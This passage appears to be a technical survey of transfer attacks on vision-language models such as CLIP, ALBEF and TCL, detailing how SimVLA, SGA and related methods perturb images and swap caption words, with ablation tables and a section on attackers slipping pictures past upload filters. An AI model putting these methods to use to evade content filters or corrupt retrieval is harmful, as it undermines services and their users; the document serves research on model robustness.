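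| CMI-Attack | 62.17 | 41.84 | 49.04 | 18.67 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 73.02 | 52.15 | 74.07 | 25.13 |

None of the three papers tested its method against the other two. Each compared its method with SGA, using the same rates as those from 2023, and HQA-VLAttack's paper also included DRA. The strongest method that Pei and colleagues compared theirs with, at the same limit, was SA-AET. HQA-VLAttack's lead is too large for small differences in set-up to explain, but the order of the weaker methods is less certain.

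HQA-VLAttack also does more work than SGA under the same pixel limit. It tries many more words and optimizes the image for two objectives in turn.

Yu and colleagues compared DeBias-Attack with SGA, DRA, SA-AET and GLEAM at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but not with CMI-Attack or HQA-VLAttack. DeBias-Attack computes about four gradients per step. At the same limit, 2S-GDA, which rearranges the image and widens the word search, has a higher published success rate than DeBias-Attack from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT (74.85% against 70.06%) and a lower one from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF (54.54% against 61.52%), but these rates come from separate papers. HRA's main tests used 12/255 and compared it only with other universal attacks, so they cannot show how much lower a universal attack's success rate is than that of an input-specific attack at the same limit. Ren and colleagues question whether complicated losses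 help on unseen models.

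## The case for a simpler attack

Ren and colleagues argue that much of this added complexity is unhelpful or even harmful. They say the three-stage pipeline that SGA introduced makes the wrong comparisons between image and text, and too many of them. Their alternative, the Simple Vision-Language Attack (SimVLA), changes the first two stages and removes the third.

Before settling on SimVLA, Ren and colleagues tried the more complicated triplet and circle losses, which compare a matching image-caption pair with mismatched ones. These losses mostly raised success on the surrogate and did little or nothing for transfer.

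### Three corrections

The first correction concerns which word to replace. BERT-Attack picks the word whose absence shifts the caption's embedding most. The image plays no part in this choice, although the attack is meant to break the match between caption and image. If $t_{\backslash w}$ is the caption with word $w$ hidden, BERT-Attack picks

$$w^*=\underset{w}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(t)\,\|\,f_T(t_{\backslash w})\big)$$

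SimVLA replaces the caption's embedding with the image's:

$$w^*=\underset{w}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(c(v)\,\|\,f_T(t_{\backslash w})\big),\qquad c(v)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}f_I(v+\delta_i)$$

Here $c(v)$ is the average embedding of four noisy copies of the clean image. The noise $\delta_i$ can change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, but it appears only in these temporary copies.

The two rules can pick different words. Suppose the image's embedding points at 0 degrees and the caption's at 20 degrees. Hiding one word moves the caption to −15 degrees, and hiding another moves it to 45 degrees. The first word causes the larger shift, 35 degrees against 25, so BERT-Attack would replace it. But without that word, the caption is closer to the image than before. SimVLA would replace the second word, because the caption matches the image much less well without it. (This example measures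 distance by angle, while the attacks use the KL divergence.)

BERT then proposes substitutes as usual, and SimVLA keeps the one with the lowest cosine similarity to $c(v)$.

The second correction concerns the captions that guide the image. Ren and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog playing with a ball, with the caption "a dog plays with a ball under the guidance of owner". The owner is barely visible or not in the picture at all, so moving the image away from "owner" wastes part of a very small pixel budget. SimVLA therefore hides each word of the altered caption in turn, finds the one whose absence leaves the caption closest to $c(v)$, and removes it. With $\hat t_j$ as the shortened version of the image's $j$-th altered caption, the image attack looks for

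$$v'=\underset{\tilde v\,\in\,B[v,\epsilon_v]}{\arg\max}\;-\sum_{j=1}^{M}s(\tilde v,\hat t_j)$$

Removing one or two words worked best, and removing more discarded too much information. The word to remove was the same for any two of the four models in 35% to 56% of cases, compared with about 9% for a random choice. The choice therefore depends partly on the picture, but also heavily on the surrogate.

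This step may not work quite as the example suggests, because it runs on the caption after BERT-Attack has changed it. If the first stage has turned "dog" into "cat", the word that fits the picture worst is probably "cat", so SimVLA may often remove the substitute it has just inserted. That could still help, because the image would then move away from the rest of the true caption, which describes things that are in the picture.

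The third correction deletes the second text attack. In SGA, this stage makes the final word choice to suit the altered image. That image is already fitted to the surrogate, so Ren and colleagues expect the new word to be fitted to the surrogate too. In their test on SGA, the extra stage separated the pairs further on ALBEF but made the attack less successful on CLIP-ViT. SimVLA keeps the first-stage caption, which depends only on the clean image.

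Earlier attacks made two of these corrections. CMI-Attack and 2S-GDA both dropped the second text attack, and 2S-GDA, by Chen and colleagues, also used the image's embedding to find the important words in a caption.

### Why a flat region might transfer better

Ren and colleagues also rely on an older idea from attacks on image classifiers, that an adversarial image transfers better if the loss is also high for the images close to it. Qin, Fan and colleagues developed this idea into an attack called RAP, described in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022).

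The surrogate's loss landscape might have two peaks, a sharp one that reaches 1.0 but drops to 0.5 a short distance away, and a flatter one that reaches only 0.9 but is still at 0.85 at the same distance. PGD is more likely to end at the sharp peak because it is higher. If the target has the same landscape shifted by that distance, and the attack needs a loss of 0.7 to succeed, the image from the sharp peak fails with a loss of 0.5, while the image from the flatter peak succeeds with 0.85.

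RAP looks for flat peaks by maximizing the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

$$\max_{v'}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\xi}L(v'+n)$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 for the sharp peak and 0.85 for the flat one, so RAP picks the flat one. But RAP takes a lot of computation, because finding the worst nearby point requires its own series of gradient steps. With 400 main steps, and ten inner steps for each of the last 300, RAP needs about 3,400 gradients per image.

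Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, use less computation by reusing gradients from the attack's earlier steps to estimate where the nearby low point lies. They call this previous gradient inversion approximation (PGIA). SimVLA combines it with momentum, and Ren and colleagues call the result MIM-PGIA.

1. The attack makes four noisy copies $x_{k,i}$ of the current image.
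2. It moves each copy a little, using the difference between that copy's two previous gradients:

$$x'_{k,i}=x_{k,i}-\gamma\,\frac{g_{k-2,i}-g_{k-1,i}}{\|g_{k-2,i}-g_{k-1,i}\|_2}$$

3. It computes the gradients at the four moved copies and adds their average to a running sum.
4. It moves each pixel of the current image by the sign of that sum.

The simplest version of PGIA moves each copy against its last gradient. Qiu and colleagues switched to the difference between two gradients because it transferred better in their tests.

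The move in SimVLA's second step seems to be tiny. Ren and colleagues found $\gamma=0.1$ worked best. ALBEF's input has 442,368 pixel values, so if they run from 0 to 1, a move of total length 0.1 changes a typical value by about 0.04 levels out of 255. Qiu and colleagues moved each value by up to 2.4 levels, although they also allowed a pixel change eight times as large. If the code follows the printed formula, most of SimVLA's benefit probably comes from momentum and averaging over noisy copies.

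In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that attacks such as RAP can settle on a poor peak if they search too small a neighbourhood. They also describe "deceptive" flat spots, where the loss is level close to the image but changes sharply slightly further away.

Researchers also dispute whether flatness is enough. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) derived an upper bound on how much the loss can change between the surrogate and the target in *Transferability Bound Theory*. The bound depends on how much the two models differ on clean images and on the slope and curvature of the surrogate's output at the adversarial image. They conclude that a flatter adversarial image does not necessarily transfer better. An upper bound can show that flatness alone doesn't guarantee better transfer, but it can't show that flatness is useless.

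Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on RAP, reached a similar view. Their analysis in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* guarantees transfer only if the attacker also limits the gap between surrogate and target models. They therefore look for regions that are flat on several different surrogates at once, whereas SimVLA uses only one surrogate.

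Ren and colleagues describe MIM-PGIA as an auxiliary, off-the-shelf part that an attacker can replace with PGD, and their results support this. With ALBEF as the surrogate, replacing MIM-PGIA with PGD lowered SimVLA's text-retrieval rate at R@1 from 63.65% to 59.43% on TCL, but only from 52.52% to 50.67% on CLIP-ViT. This fits the theory of Zheng, Wu and colleagues, because TCL is much closer to ALBEF than CLIP is. Adding MIM-PGIA to SGA, DRA and SA-AET changed their rates on the three unseen models by between −1.2 and +2.0 points. None of them matched SimVLA, even when SimVLA used PGD.

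### Retrieval results under common settings

Ren and colleagues ran all four attacks themselves at the usual limits on pixel and word changes. The table gives R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Surrogate → target | SGA (%) | DRA (%) | SA-AET (%) | SimVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 45.84 | 48.16 | 54.69 | 63.65 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 32.39 | 36.69 | 37.81 | 52.52 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 38.44 | 44.19 | 45.85 | 55.56 |
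| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 12.41 | 13.24 | 13.87 | 22.00 |
| ALBEF → ALBEF (white-box) | 96.98 | 96.30 | 97.08 | 94.79 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-ViT (white-box) | 99.14 | 99.02 | 98.65 | 95.21 |

The first three columns are good evidence for the complaint about complexity. In transfer from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, two generations of more elaborate sampling improved on SGA by less than 1.5 points. In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SA-AET led DRA by nine points in the published results at 8/255, but by only about one point here at 2/255.

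SimVLA then adds almost 15 points on that pair and eight from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. The gap is far larger than the usual differences between reruns. For example, DRA's paper reports 39.14% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, 2.5 points more than this table. The gains are similar on MSCOCO, where SimVLA reached 71.12% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and SA-AET reached 61.50%.

Transfer from CLIP to the fused models is still weak. SimVLA attacks computed on CLIP-ViT succeeded against ALBEF 4.20% of the time at R@10. This is higher than SA-AET's 1.60%, but ALBEF still returned a correct caption in its first ten results for nearly all the queries it had handled correctly before.

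SimVLA does worse than SGA on the surrogate. The difference is two to four points at R@1 and much larger at R@10, where SimVLA broke 83.10% of ALBEF's matches and SGA broke 91.90%. Ren and colleagues say that white-box success is not the aim. SimVLA's lower rate on the surrogate and higher rates elsewhere would be expected if SGA overfits, but a simpler explanation for the lower rate is that SimVLA no longer adjusts the final word to suit the finished image.

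### Time and memory

Ren and colleagues also measured the cost of attacking the Flickr30k test set with ALBEF as the surrogate.

| Attack | Time (seconds) | Peak GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 3,213 | 7,180 |
| DRA | 6,238 | 7,292 |
| SA-AET | 8,040 | 9,737 |
| SimVLA | 2,873 | 4,504 |

SimVLA took 36% of SA-AET's time and used 46% of its memory. Ren and colleagues ran SA-AET on an L40S graphics card and the other attacks on an older RTX 3090. The L40S is generally faster, so SA-AET would probably have taken longer on the RTX 3090.

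SimVLA uses 37% less memory than SGA but takes only 11% less time. Little of the time saving comes from deleting the second text attack, which accounts for only 4% to 6% of the running time of SGA, DRA and SA-AET. Without that stage, they took 3,034, 6,013 and 7,755 seconds respectively. DRA and SA-AET are slow mainly because their image attacks compute many extra gradients. SimVLA uses four noisy copies of the image per step, while SGA uses five resized ones, which may explain some of the remaining time difference between the two.

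### How much of SGA remains

SimVLA keeps much of what it criticizes. It still moves the image away from the average of all its captions and computes gradients on several copies of the image, with random noise instead of SGA's mix of noise and resizing. The text and the image also still guide each other. SimVLA uses the image more than SGA does when it chooses the first word change, and it adds a comparison between image and caption to decide which word to remove.

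SimVLA is therefore closer to a revision of SGA than a refutation. Ren and colleagues describe their aim as enriching the interaction between image and text while removing operations that don't help. Their results count against the elaborate sampling in DRA and SA-AET, at least at 2/255, but not against using sets of captions or cross-modal guidance.

The results also don't show that the simplest attack is the strongest. Ren and colleagues did not test CMI-Attack or HQA-VLAttack. Fu and colleagues reported 62.17% for CMI-Attack from ALBEF to TCL at the same limits. That is only 1.5 points below SimVLA, although SimVLA leads by almost 11 points on CLIP-ViT. The more elaborate HQA-VLAttack has higher published rates than SimVLA on three of the four transfer pairs in the table above. On the fourth, from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, the rates are nearly equal, at 52.15% for HQA-VLAttack and 52.52% for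 SimVLA.

HQA-VLAttack and SimVLA attack the image in very different ways, but both choose which word to replace by checking the caption against the image. SGA, DRA and SA-AET choose the word using only the caption.

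## Whether the image or the altered word carries the transfer

The results for HQA-VLAttack and SimVLA suggest that the choice of word matters a lot, although most work since SGA has focused on the image.

In tests that change only the image or only the caption, the altered image breaks more matches when attacks transfer between ALBEF and TCL, while the altered word breaks more for every other pair of models. Some of the matches broken by the altered word may not be model errors, because the new word can make the caption false.

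### Each change on its own

Lu and colleagues tested SGA's altered images with clean captions and its altered captions with clean images. The table compares these with the full attack and with BERT-Attack, which picks its word without using the image. All figures are R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Surrogate → target | BERT-Attack, word only (%) | SGA, word only (%) | SGA, image only (%) | SGA, both (%) |
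|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → ALBEF (white-box) | 11.57 | 13.03 | 90.82 | 97.24 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 12.64 | 12.64 | 21.18 | 45.42 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 29.33 | 27.24 | 10.92 | 33.38 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 30.40 | 29.89 | 11.24 | 38.76 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 9.59 | 8.13 | 3.86 | 13.40 |

On ALBEF itself, the image change accounts for nearly all of SGA's success. The image change is still stronger than the word change on TCL, but weaker on CLIP-ViT, where BERT-Attack reaches 29.33% without changing the image and the full SGA adds only four points.

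Across the 12 pairs of different models, the image change did better than the word change only from ALBEF to TCL and from TCL to ALBEF (27.11% against 10.84%). These are the two most closely related models. Between the two CLIP models, the word change did better in both directions.

The two changes also combine differently on the two targets. Let $p_w$ and $p_i$ be the success rates of the word change and the image change. If the changes acted independently, the joint rate would be

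$$1-(1-p_w)(1-p_i)$$

For ALBEF to TCL this gives 31.1%, well below the 45.42% that SGA achieved, so many of TCL's matches must survive either change alone but not both. This would make sense if each change reduces the correct caption's lead. For example, if the lead is 0.10 and each change reduces it by 0.06, only the two together break the match.

For transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, the formula gives 35.2%, slightly more than SGA's 33.38%. In this case, the image change probably breaks fragile matches, many of which the word change also breaks.

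SGA depends on both changes when it attacks TCL, losing 24 points without the word change and 33 without the image change. On CLIP-ViT, it loses 22 points without the word change but only six without the image change.

At R@10, the word change has almost no effect on TCL. It pushes the correct captions out of the top ten for 0.80% of queries, compared with 5.91% for the image change and 16.48% for both. On CLIP-ViT, the rates are 7.52% for the word change, 1.52% for the image change and 9.04% for both.

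### Why the word transfers so well

How often a word change succeeds depends on the target model and hardly at all on the surrogate used to choose the word. The next table gives BERT-Attack's R@1 rates for text retrieval, with one column for each surrogate.

| Target | Word chosen on ALBEF (%) | On TCL (%) | On CLIP-ViT (%) | On CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 11.57 | 11.89 | 9.59 | 8.86 |
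| TCL | 12.64 | 14.54 | 11.80 | 12.33 |
| CLIP-ViT | 29.33 | 29.69 | 28.34 | 27.12 |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.69 | 33.46 | 30.40 | 30.40 |

Word substitutions chosen on ALBEF broke slightly more of CLIP-ViT's matches than substitutions chosen on CLIP-ViT itself. PGD images, by contrast, broke 70.92% of CLIP-ViT's matches when made on CLIP-ViT, but only 8.96%, 7.48% and 1.10% when made on ALBEF, TCL and CLIP-CNN.

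A likely reason is that an attacker has much less room to overfit with words. PGD can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values to suit one encoder, but BERT-Attack picks from ten candidates at one position. Changing one ordinary word to another also affects every text encoder, while a faint pixel pattern may have no effect on a different image encoder.

Even the image-only rates on CLIP may overstate how much the pixel pattern contributes. Lu and colleagues ran ten versions of PGD and Co-Attack on images alone, using ALBEF or TCL as the surrogate. The attacks' success rates ranged from 31% to 78% on the surrogate, but only from 7.1% to 9.0% on CLIP-ViT. If the pixel patterns were responsible for the successes on CLIP-ViT, one would expect the attacks that were stronger on the surrogate to do noticeably better there too.

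Shrinking the images to CLIP's input size may by itself break around 7% of the matches. Images made on CLIP-CNN need no resizing, and their attack success rates on CLIP-ViT were only 1.10% for PGD, 1.84% for Co-Attack and 3.19% for SGA. Running the same test with resized but otherwise unaltered images would show how many matches resizing breaks. If it breaks around 7%, SGA's perturbation accounts for only about four of the 10.92 percentage points in its success rate when images made on ALBEF are tested on CLIP-ViT.

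Ren and colleagues also conclude that text attacks help transfer more than image attacks do, and give this as a reason for changing the text first. They base this on a comparison of BERT-Attack with PGD, a weak image attack. On TCL, SGA's stronger image change beats the word change, so the conclusion depends on both the image attack and the target.

*MAA* (2025) instead tries to improve the image change. It attributes poor transfer to images that exploit the particular features and regions the surrogate uses to connect pictures with text, and it alters low-level image details to make the attack less dependent on them. This explanation fits the results for images, but the image change in an attack on CLIP would have to improve a lot to matter as much as changing one word.

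### Larger limits on words and pixels

Ren and colleagues varied SimVLA's two limits separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate. These are again R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Words replaced | Pixel limit | TCL (%) | CLIP-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 46.26 | 47.61 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 63.65 | 52.52 |
| 1 | 4/255 | 74.18 | 55.95 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 82.82 | 63.31 |
| 1 | 16/255 | 91.04 | 72.15 |
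| 2 | 2/255 | 80.40 | 69.33 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 92.20 | 83.93 |
| 5 | 2/255 | 98.21 | 93.87 |

Replacing five words instead of one increases the success rate on CLIP-ViT from 52.52% to 93.87%, while raising the pixel limit from 2/255 to 16/255 increases it only to 72.15%. Replacing two words instead of one adds almost 17 points, which is more than the gain from quadrupling the pixel limit.

The limits on word changes and pixel changes have no common unit, so comparing results across them does not show that changing words is the stronger attack. Ren and colleagues found that two random picks of a word from the same caption agree 9.37% of the time, which suggests captions of about 11 words. Five replacements would then change nearly half the caption. A pixel limit of 16/255 lets each value move by about 6% of its range. The resulting pattern may be visible, but people can still tell what the picture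 shows.

At the upper limit of both scales, a successful attack also doesn't reveal a flaw in the model. An attacker who may replace every word can write a different sentence, and one who may change every pixel by any amount can supply a different picture. A mismatch is then the correct output. Changing five words out of 11 is much closer to that limit than changing pixels by 16 levels out of 255. A fair comparison would need a shared measure of damage, such as how often people say that an altered picture or caption no longer means what the original did.

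It is safer to compare TCL and CLIP-ViT on a single scale. Halving the pixel limit from 2/255 to 1/255 lowers SimVLA's result by 17 points on TCL but only five on CLIP-ViT. This agrees with separate tests of SGA, where the image mattered much more on TCL.

Ren and colleagues offer as evidence for SimVLA that it transfers better from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at 1/255 than DRA does at 2/255 (47.61% against 36.69%). Since the image change has little effect on this transfer, the lead probably comes from SimVLA's choice of word.

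### Whether the altered caption is still true

Zhang and colleagues describe the replacement words as consistent in meaning, but the text limit only restricts how many words can change. Attacks such as SGA keep the substitute that most reduces the caption's similarity to the image, which favours words that make the caption false.

For a picture captioned "a man rides a horse on the beach", BERT might generate both "pony" and "bicycle" as replacements for "horse", and "bicycle" will usually lower the caption's similarity to the picture more. If the collection also has a picture of a man cycling by the sea, a model that ranks it first has handled the new caption correctly, but the test would still count this as a successful attack.

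But the model can still be wrong to rank another picture first when the altered word is false of the original picture. If no other picture fits the new caption better, the man on the horse is still the best match. To tell whether the model made a mistake, someone would have to look at the picture it ranked first after the attack and judge whether that picture fits the altered caption.

The published checks are less direct. Ren and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each original word and its replacement, which averaged 0.942 for SGA, 0.943 for DRA and SA-AET, and 0.951 for SimVLA. SimVLA therefore doesn't seem to gain its extra success by choosing more distant words. But they gave no baseline, such as the score for two unrelated words, so it is hard to tell whether 0.94 is high. Two words can also score highly because they appear in similar sentences, as "horse" and "bicycle"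 do after "rides a".

HQA-VLAttack is the best evidence that an attack can transfer well with some control over meaning, because its word vectors should exclude most antonyms. But Liu and colleagues report no study with human participants, and their similarity threshold is fairly loose. Excluding antonyms also matters less for captions than for film reviews, because swapping words that aren't antonyms, such as "red" and "pink", can still make a caption false.

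CMI-Attack's results suggest, by contrast, that a change of meaning does help, since the attack did much worse with dictionary synonyms than with BERT's suggestions. Some of that drop may come from having fewer candidates to try, because many words have few listed synonyms.

Research on text-only attacks gives more reason for doubt. For *BERT-ATTACK*, Li and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of two tasks. The altered texts scored 3.7 and 3.9 for meaning, close to the originals. The judges gave the expected label for 85% of the altered film reviews, but for only 70% of the altered examples in MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

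Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing one of those words makes the relation hard to judge. Changing a word in a caption has much the same effect on its relation to the picture. A negative film review stays negative if "horse" becomes "bicycle", but a caption with the same change no longer describes its picture.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had crowdworkers judge word substitutions from four attacks, including BERT-Attack. For each attack, they judged 100 pairs of original and substitute words alone and another 100 with the surrounding text. They tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, for every attack and with or without context. The paper concludes that taking the first 48 or 50 suggestions from a model like BERT doesn't work without a further limit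 on word similarity. The attacks on VLP models use only the first ten, which should fit the sentence better but need not be closer in meaning.

Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers word the question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking people whether two sentences are "similar", because they may say yes when the sentences differ by only a few words but have different meanings. This problem is especially likely with captions in which one word has been changed.

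Choosing substitutes by meaning helps but doesn't remove the problem. The attacks in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) chose substitutes using sememes, basic units of word meaning, and people judged 78% to 79% of the altered sentences valid. That test used sentiment classification, so the share of captions that stay true could well be lower.

Nobody can yet say how many successful attacks on VLP models are correct responses to a changed caption. This uncertainty mainly affects the CLIP results, where the altered word matters most. It is greater still when researchers ask a chat model whether the altered caption matches the picture, because "no" may be the right answer. The image-only success rates avoid the problem because those attacks leave the captions unchanged.

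### Who could change both

Someone who posts a captioned photo or lists an item for sale controls both the image and the text, so they can write any caption and have no reason to change only one word. The one-word limit makes more sense for an attacker who tampers with other people's captions and wants to avoid notice. That attacker needs access to the service's stored data or to the traffic between the service and its users.

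Many realistic attackers control only the image. A person might want to get a picture past a filter that compares uploads with the operator's list of banned descriptions, or to keep a stored picture out of search results, and in both cases other people write the text. An attacker who controls only the text query is harder to imagine, because people who alter their own queries mostly spoil their own results.

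Lu and colleagues say that SGA consistently beats earlier methods even when the attacker can change only the query. Their results support this for image queries, where SGA's image change did better than Co-Attack's on every unseen model. SGA's word change sometimes did worse. For example, when attacks made on TCL were transferred to ALBEF, it broke 24.77% of image-retrieval matches, compared with 27.13% for Co-Attack's.

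For someone who controls only the image, these are the relevant rates for SGA on Flickr30k at the usual pixel limit of 2/255:

| Surrogate → target | Text retrieval, R@1 (%) | Text retrieval, R@10 (%) | Image retrieval, R@1 (%) | Image retrieval, R@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 21.18 | 5.91 | 28.00 | 9.16 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 10.92 | 1.52 | 16.72 | 4.34 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 11.24 | 2.68 | 15.68 | 5.08 |
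| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 3.86 | 0.20 | 7.69 | 1.52 |

The text-retrieval columns apply to an attacker who submits an altered image as a query. The image-retrieval columns apply only approximately to an attacker who alters a stored image, because the tests alter every image in the collection, and altering just one might work better.

These rates are much lower than the headline figures for joint attacks. When the attack is transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, an altered image pushes the correct captions out of the top ten for about two queries in a thousand. But an attacker who accepts a more visible pattern could probably do considerably better than the rates in the table. Raising SimVLA's pixel limit from 2/255 to 16/255, with the one-word limit unchanged, added almost 20 points to its transfer rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT.

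## Which steps of cross-modal guidance help on unseen models

Lu et al. and Fu et al. argue that an attack transfers better when the image and the text guide each other more. Ren et al. agree about some forms of guidance but say others only fit the attack more closely to the surrogate model. All three groups ran ablations, which remove or change one step of an attack at a time.

In the ablations, using the clean image to choose the word improves transfer to CLIP a lot, but choosing the word again to suit the altered image often reduces it. Neither step makes much difference against TCL, the target in most of the tests that favour more interaction. The ablations therefore don't support the general claim that more interaction means more transfer. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30k, with ALBEF as the surrogate and the usual limits of 2/255 for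 the image and one word for the text.

### More captions and more scales

Lu and colleagues varied the number of captions and the number of image sizes in SGA separately, with TCL as the target.

| Captions | Success on TCL (%) | Image scales | Success on TCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.04 | 1 | 34.04 |
| 2 | 45.52 | 3 | 44.57 |
| 3 | 45.84 | 5 | 45.94 |
| 4 | 46.05 | 7 | 44.15 |
| 5 | 45.94 | | |

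Going from one caption to five adds 5.9 points, 5.5 of which come from the second caption. Captions beyond the second help more on the stricter measure, R@10, where the rate rises from 12.53% with one caption to 15.13% with two and 16.13% with five.

If the attack moves the image away from the average caption, each additional caption should help less than the one before. Suppose each caption's embedding has a part that all the captions share and an independent part. Averaging two captions halves the variance of the independent part, and averaging five cuts it to a fifth, so the second caption provides about 60% of the reduction that five captions give.

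Extra scales help more than extra captions, adding almost 12 points, and again most of the gain comes from the first ones added. Seven scales did slightly worse than five, perhaps because the smallest copy of the image was only 96 pixels wide and had lost much of what the captions describe. The difference is small, though, and even the standard version of SGA varied by about half a point between experiments, scoring 45.42% in the main results and 45.94% here.

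The resized copies also added six to seven points on the two CLIP models when Gao and colleagues tested at 8/255, four times the usual pixel limit. Without them, SGA did about as well on those models as BERT-Attack alone, so the image attack added almost nothing even at the higher limit.

Using more scales gives the attack more views of the same image and more gradients per step, but it does not really add interaction between image and text. Lu and colleagues did not compare five sizes with five noisy copies at one size, so the benefit could come partly from averaging.

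These tests also don't fully explain why SGA transfers better than Co-Attack. Lu and colleagues never tested SGA with both one caption and one scale. If the drops in success from each restriction simply added up, SGA would still break about 28% of TCL's matches, compared with 15.21% for Co-Attack in the same paper and 18.65% in the 2026 reruns. SGA also uses a different loss function, adds noise to the image copies and chooses its final replacement word after changing the image. Some of its lead must come from these differences, or from how they combine with the captions and scales.

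### More rounds

When Lu and colleagues added another image attack and another text attack to SGA, the attack success rate on TCL rose from 45.42% to 48.37% in text retrieval and from 55.25% to 57.19% in image retrieval, but the computation doubled. The extra round may also have given the image more PGD steps, so a fairer comparison would give both versions the same number.

CMI-Attack can also repeat the stage that chooses words and collects image gradients. Using five rounds instead of one raised attack success on TCL by 2.32 points in text retrieval and 1.10 in image retrieval. Fu and colleagues kept one round to save time.

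CMI-Attack keeps most of its lead over SGA without carrying gradients over between steps. Fu and colleagues varied the factor that controls how much of the running sum of gradients is kept at each step. With the factor at zero, the attack still broke 57.96% of TCL's matches and 40.37% of CLIP-ViT's, keeping about three quarters of its lead on TCL and four fifths on CLIP-ViT.

### Text first or image first

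Lu and colleagues reported that the order of the stages hardly matters, but Ren and colleagues found that attacking the text first is much better. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target.

| Attack | Target | Image first (%) | Text first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | TCL | 45.84 | 45.42 |
| SimVLA | TCL | 62.44 | 63.65 |
| SimVLA | CLIP-CNN | 49.94 | 56.69 |
| SimVLA | CLIP-ViT | 41.60 | 52.52 |

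Lu and colleagues tested the order only on TCL, where it makes little difference to SimVLA either. On CLIP-ViT, it makes a difference of almost 11 points.

The two tests also changed different things. SimVLA chooses the word using the clean image when the text comes first, and using the altered image when the image comes first. Lu and colleagues compared text–image–text with image–text–image, and both sequences alter the image before the final word choice. Their test therefore could not have shown the advantage of choosing the final word with the clean image, even on CLIP.

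Ren and colleagues instead credit the early word change with giving the image attack a better target to move away from. Their ablations allow a rough check of this. Putting the second text attack back into SimVLA gives a version that still uses altered captions to guide the image but chooses the final word to suit the altered image. That version scored 45.77% on CLIP-ViT, so about 6.8 of the 11 points seem to come from the word choice and about four from the better guidance that Ren and colleagues describe.

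### Fitting the word to the altered image

The best evidence of overfitting to the surrogate comes from removing the last text attack from SGA. Ren and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the altered images and captions on ALBEF, along with the success rate on CLIP-ViT.

| Version of SGA | Similarity on ALBEF | CLIP-ViT, text retrieval (%) | CLIP-ViT, image retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
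| With the last text attack | −0.093 | 32.39 | 44.07 |
| Without it | −0.083 | 35.71 | 48.32 |

The lower similarity on ALBEF is expected, because the last stage chooses the substitute least similar to the altered image on that model. The loss of transfer is more informative, but it is much smaller at R@10 in text retrieval, where removing the stage raised the rate only from 8.64% to 8.84%.

To see how this could happen, suppose BERT proposes two substitutes for a word. The table gives invented numbers for how much each substitute lowers the caption's similarity with an image.

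| Substitute | Clean image | Altered image on ALBEF | Altered image on TCL | Altered image on CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The first text attack compares captions with the clean image and chooses caption A. The last one compares them with the altered image on ALBEF and chooses caption B. The pixel change has little effect on how CLIP-ViT represents the image, so A remains the better choice there. TCL responds to the change more as ALBEF does, so B loses little or no effectiveness on that model.

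Removing the last stage has mixed effects on the other two attacks that Ren and colleagues tested.

| Attack | CLIP-ViT, with / without (%) | CLIP-CNN, with / without (%) | TCL, with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 / 35.71 | 35.12 / 42.82 | 45.84 / 46.68 |
| DRA | 36.69 / 36.56 | 39.59 / 42.70 | 48.16 / 47.10 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 / 38.18 | 45.40 / 44.17 | 54.69 / 53.00 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that all three attacks benefit on average, but their figures support this only for SGA and DRA. Averaged over both retrieval tasks, R@1 and R@10, and all three targets, SGA gains 2.9 points and DRA gains 0.9, while SA-AET loses 0.3.

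This pattern makes sense because DRA already uses the clean image in part to choose its final word, and Jia and colleagues kept the same kind of objective in SA-AET. SGA in effect gives the clean image no weight. If the stage is removed, the attack keeps the word it chose using the clean image, which amounts to giving that image all the weight.

Gao and colleagues raised the clean image's weight in DRA from 60% to 80% at 8/255 and saw no gain on either CLIP model. That fits Ren and colleagues' finding that removing DRA's last stage changed nothing on CLIP-ViT, but not the three-point gain they got from removing it on CLIP-CNN.

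The last stage did more harm in 2S-GDA, where it lowered the score on CLIP-ViT by almost ten points at 8/255. A larger pixel change moves the image's representation further in ALBEF, which may make that representation a worse guide to how CLIP represents the same image.

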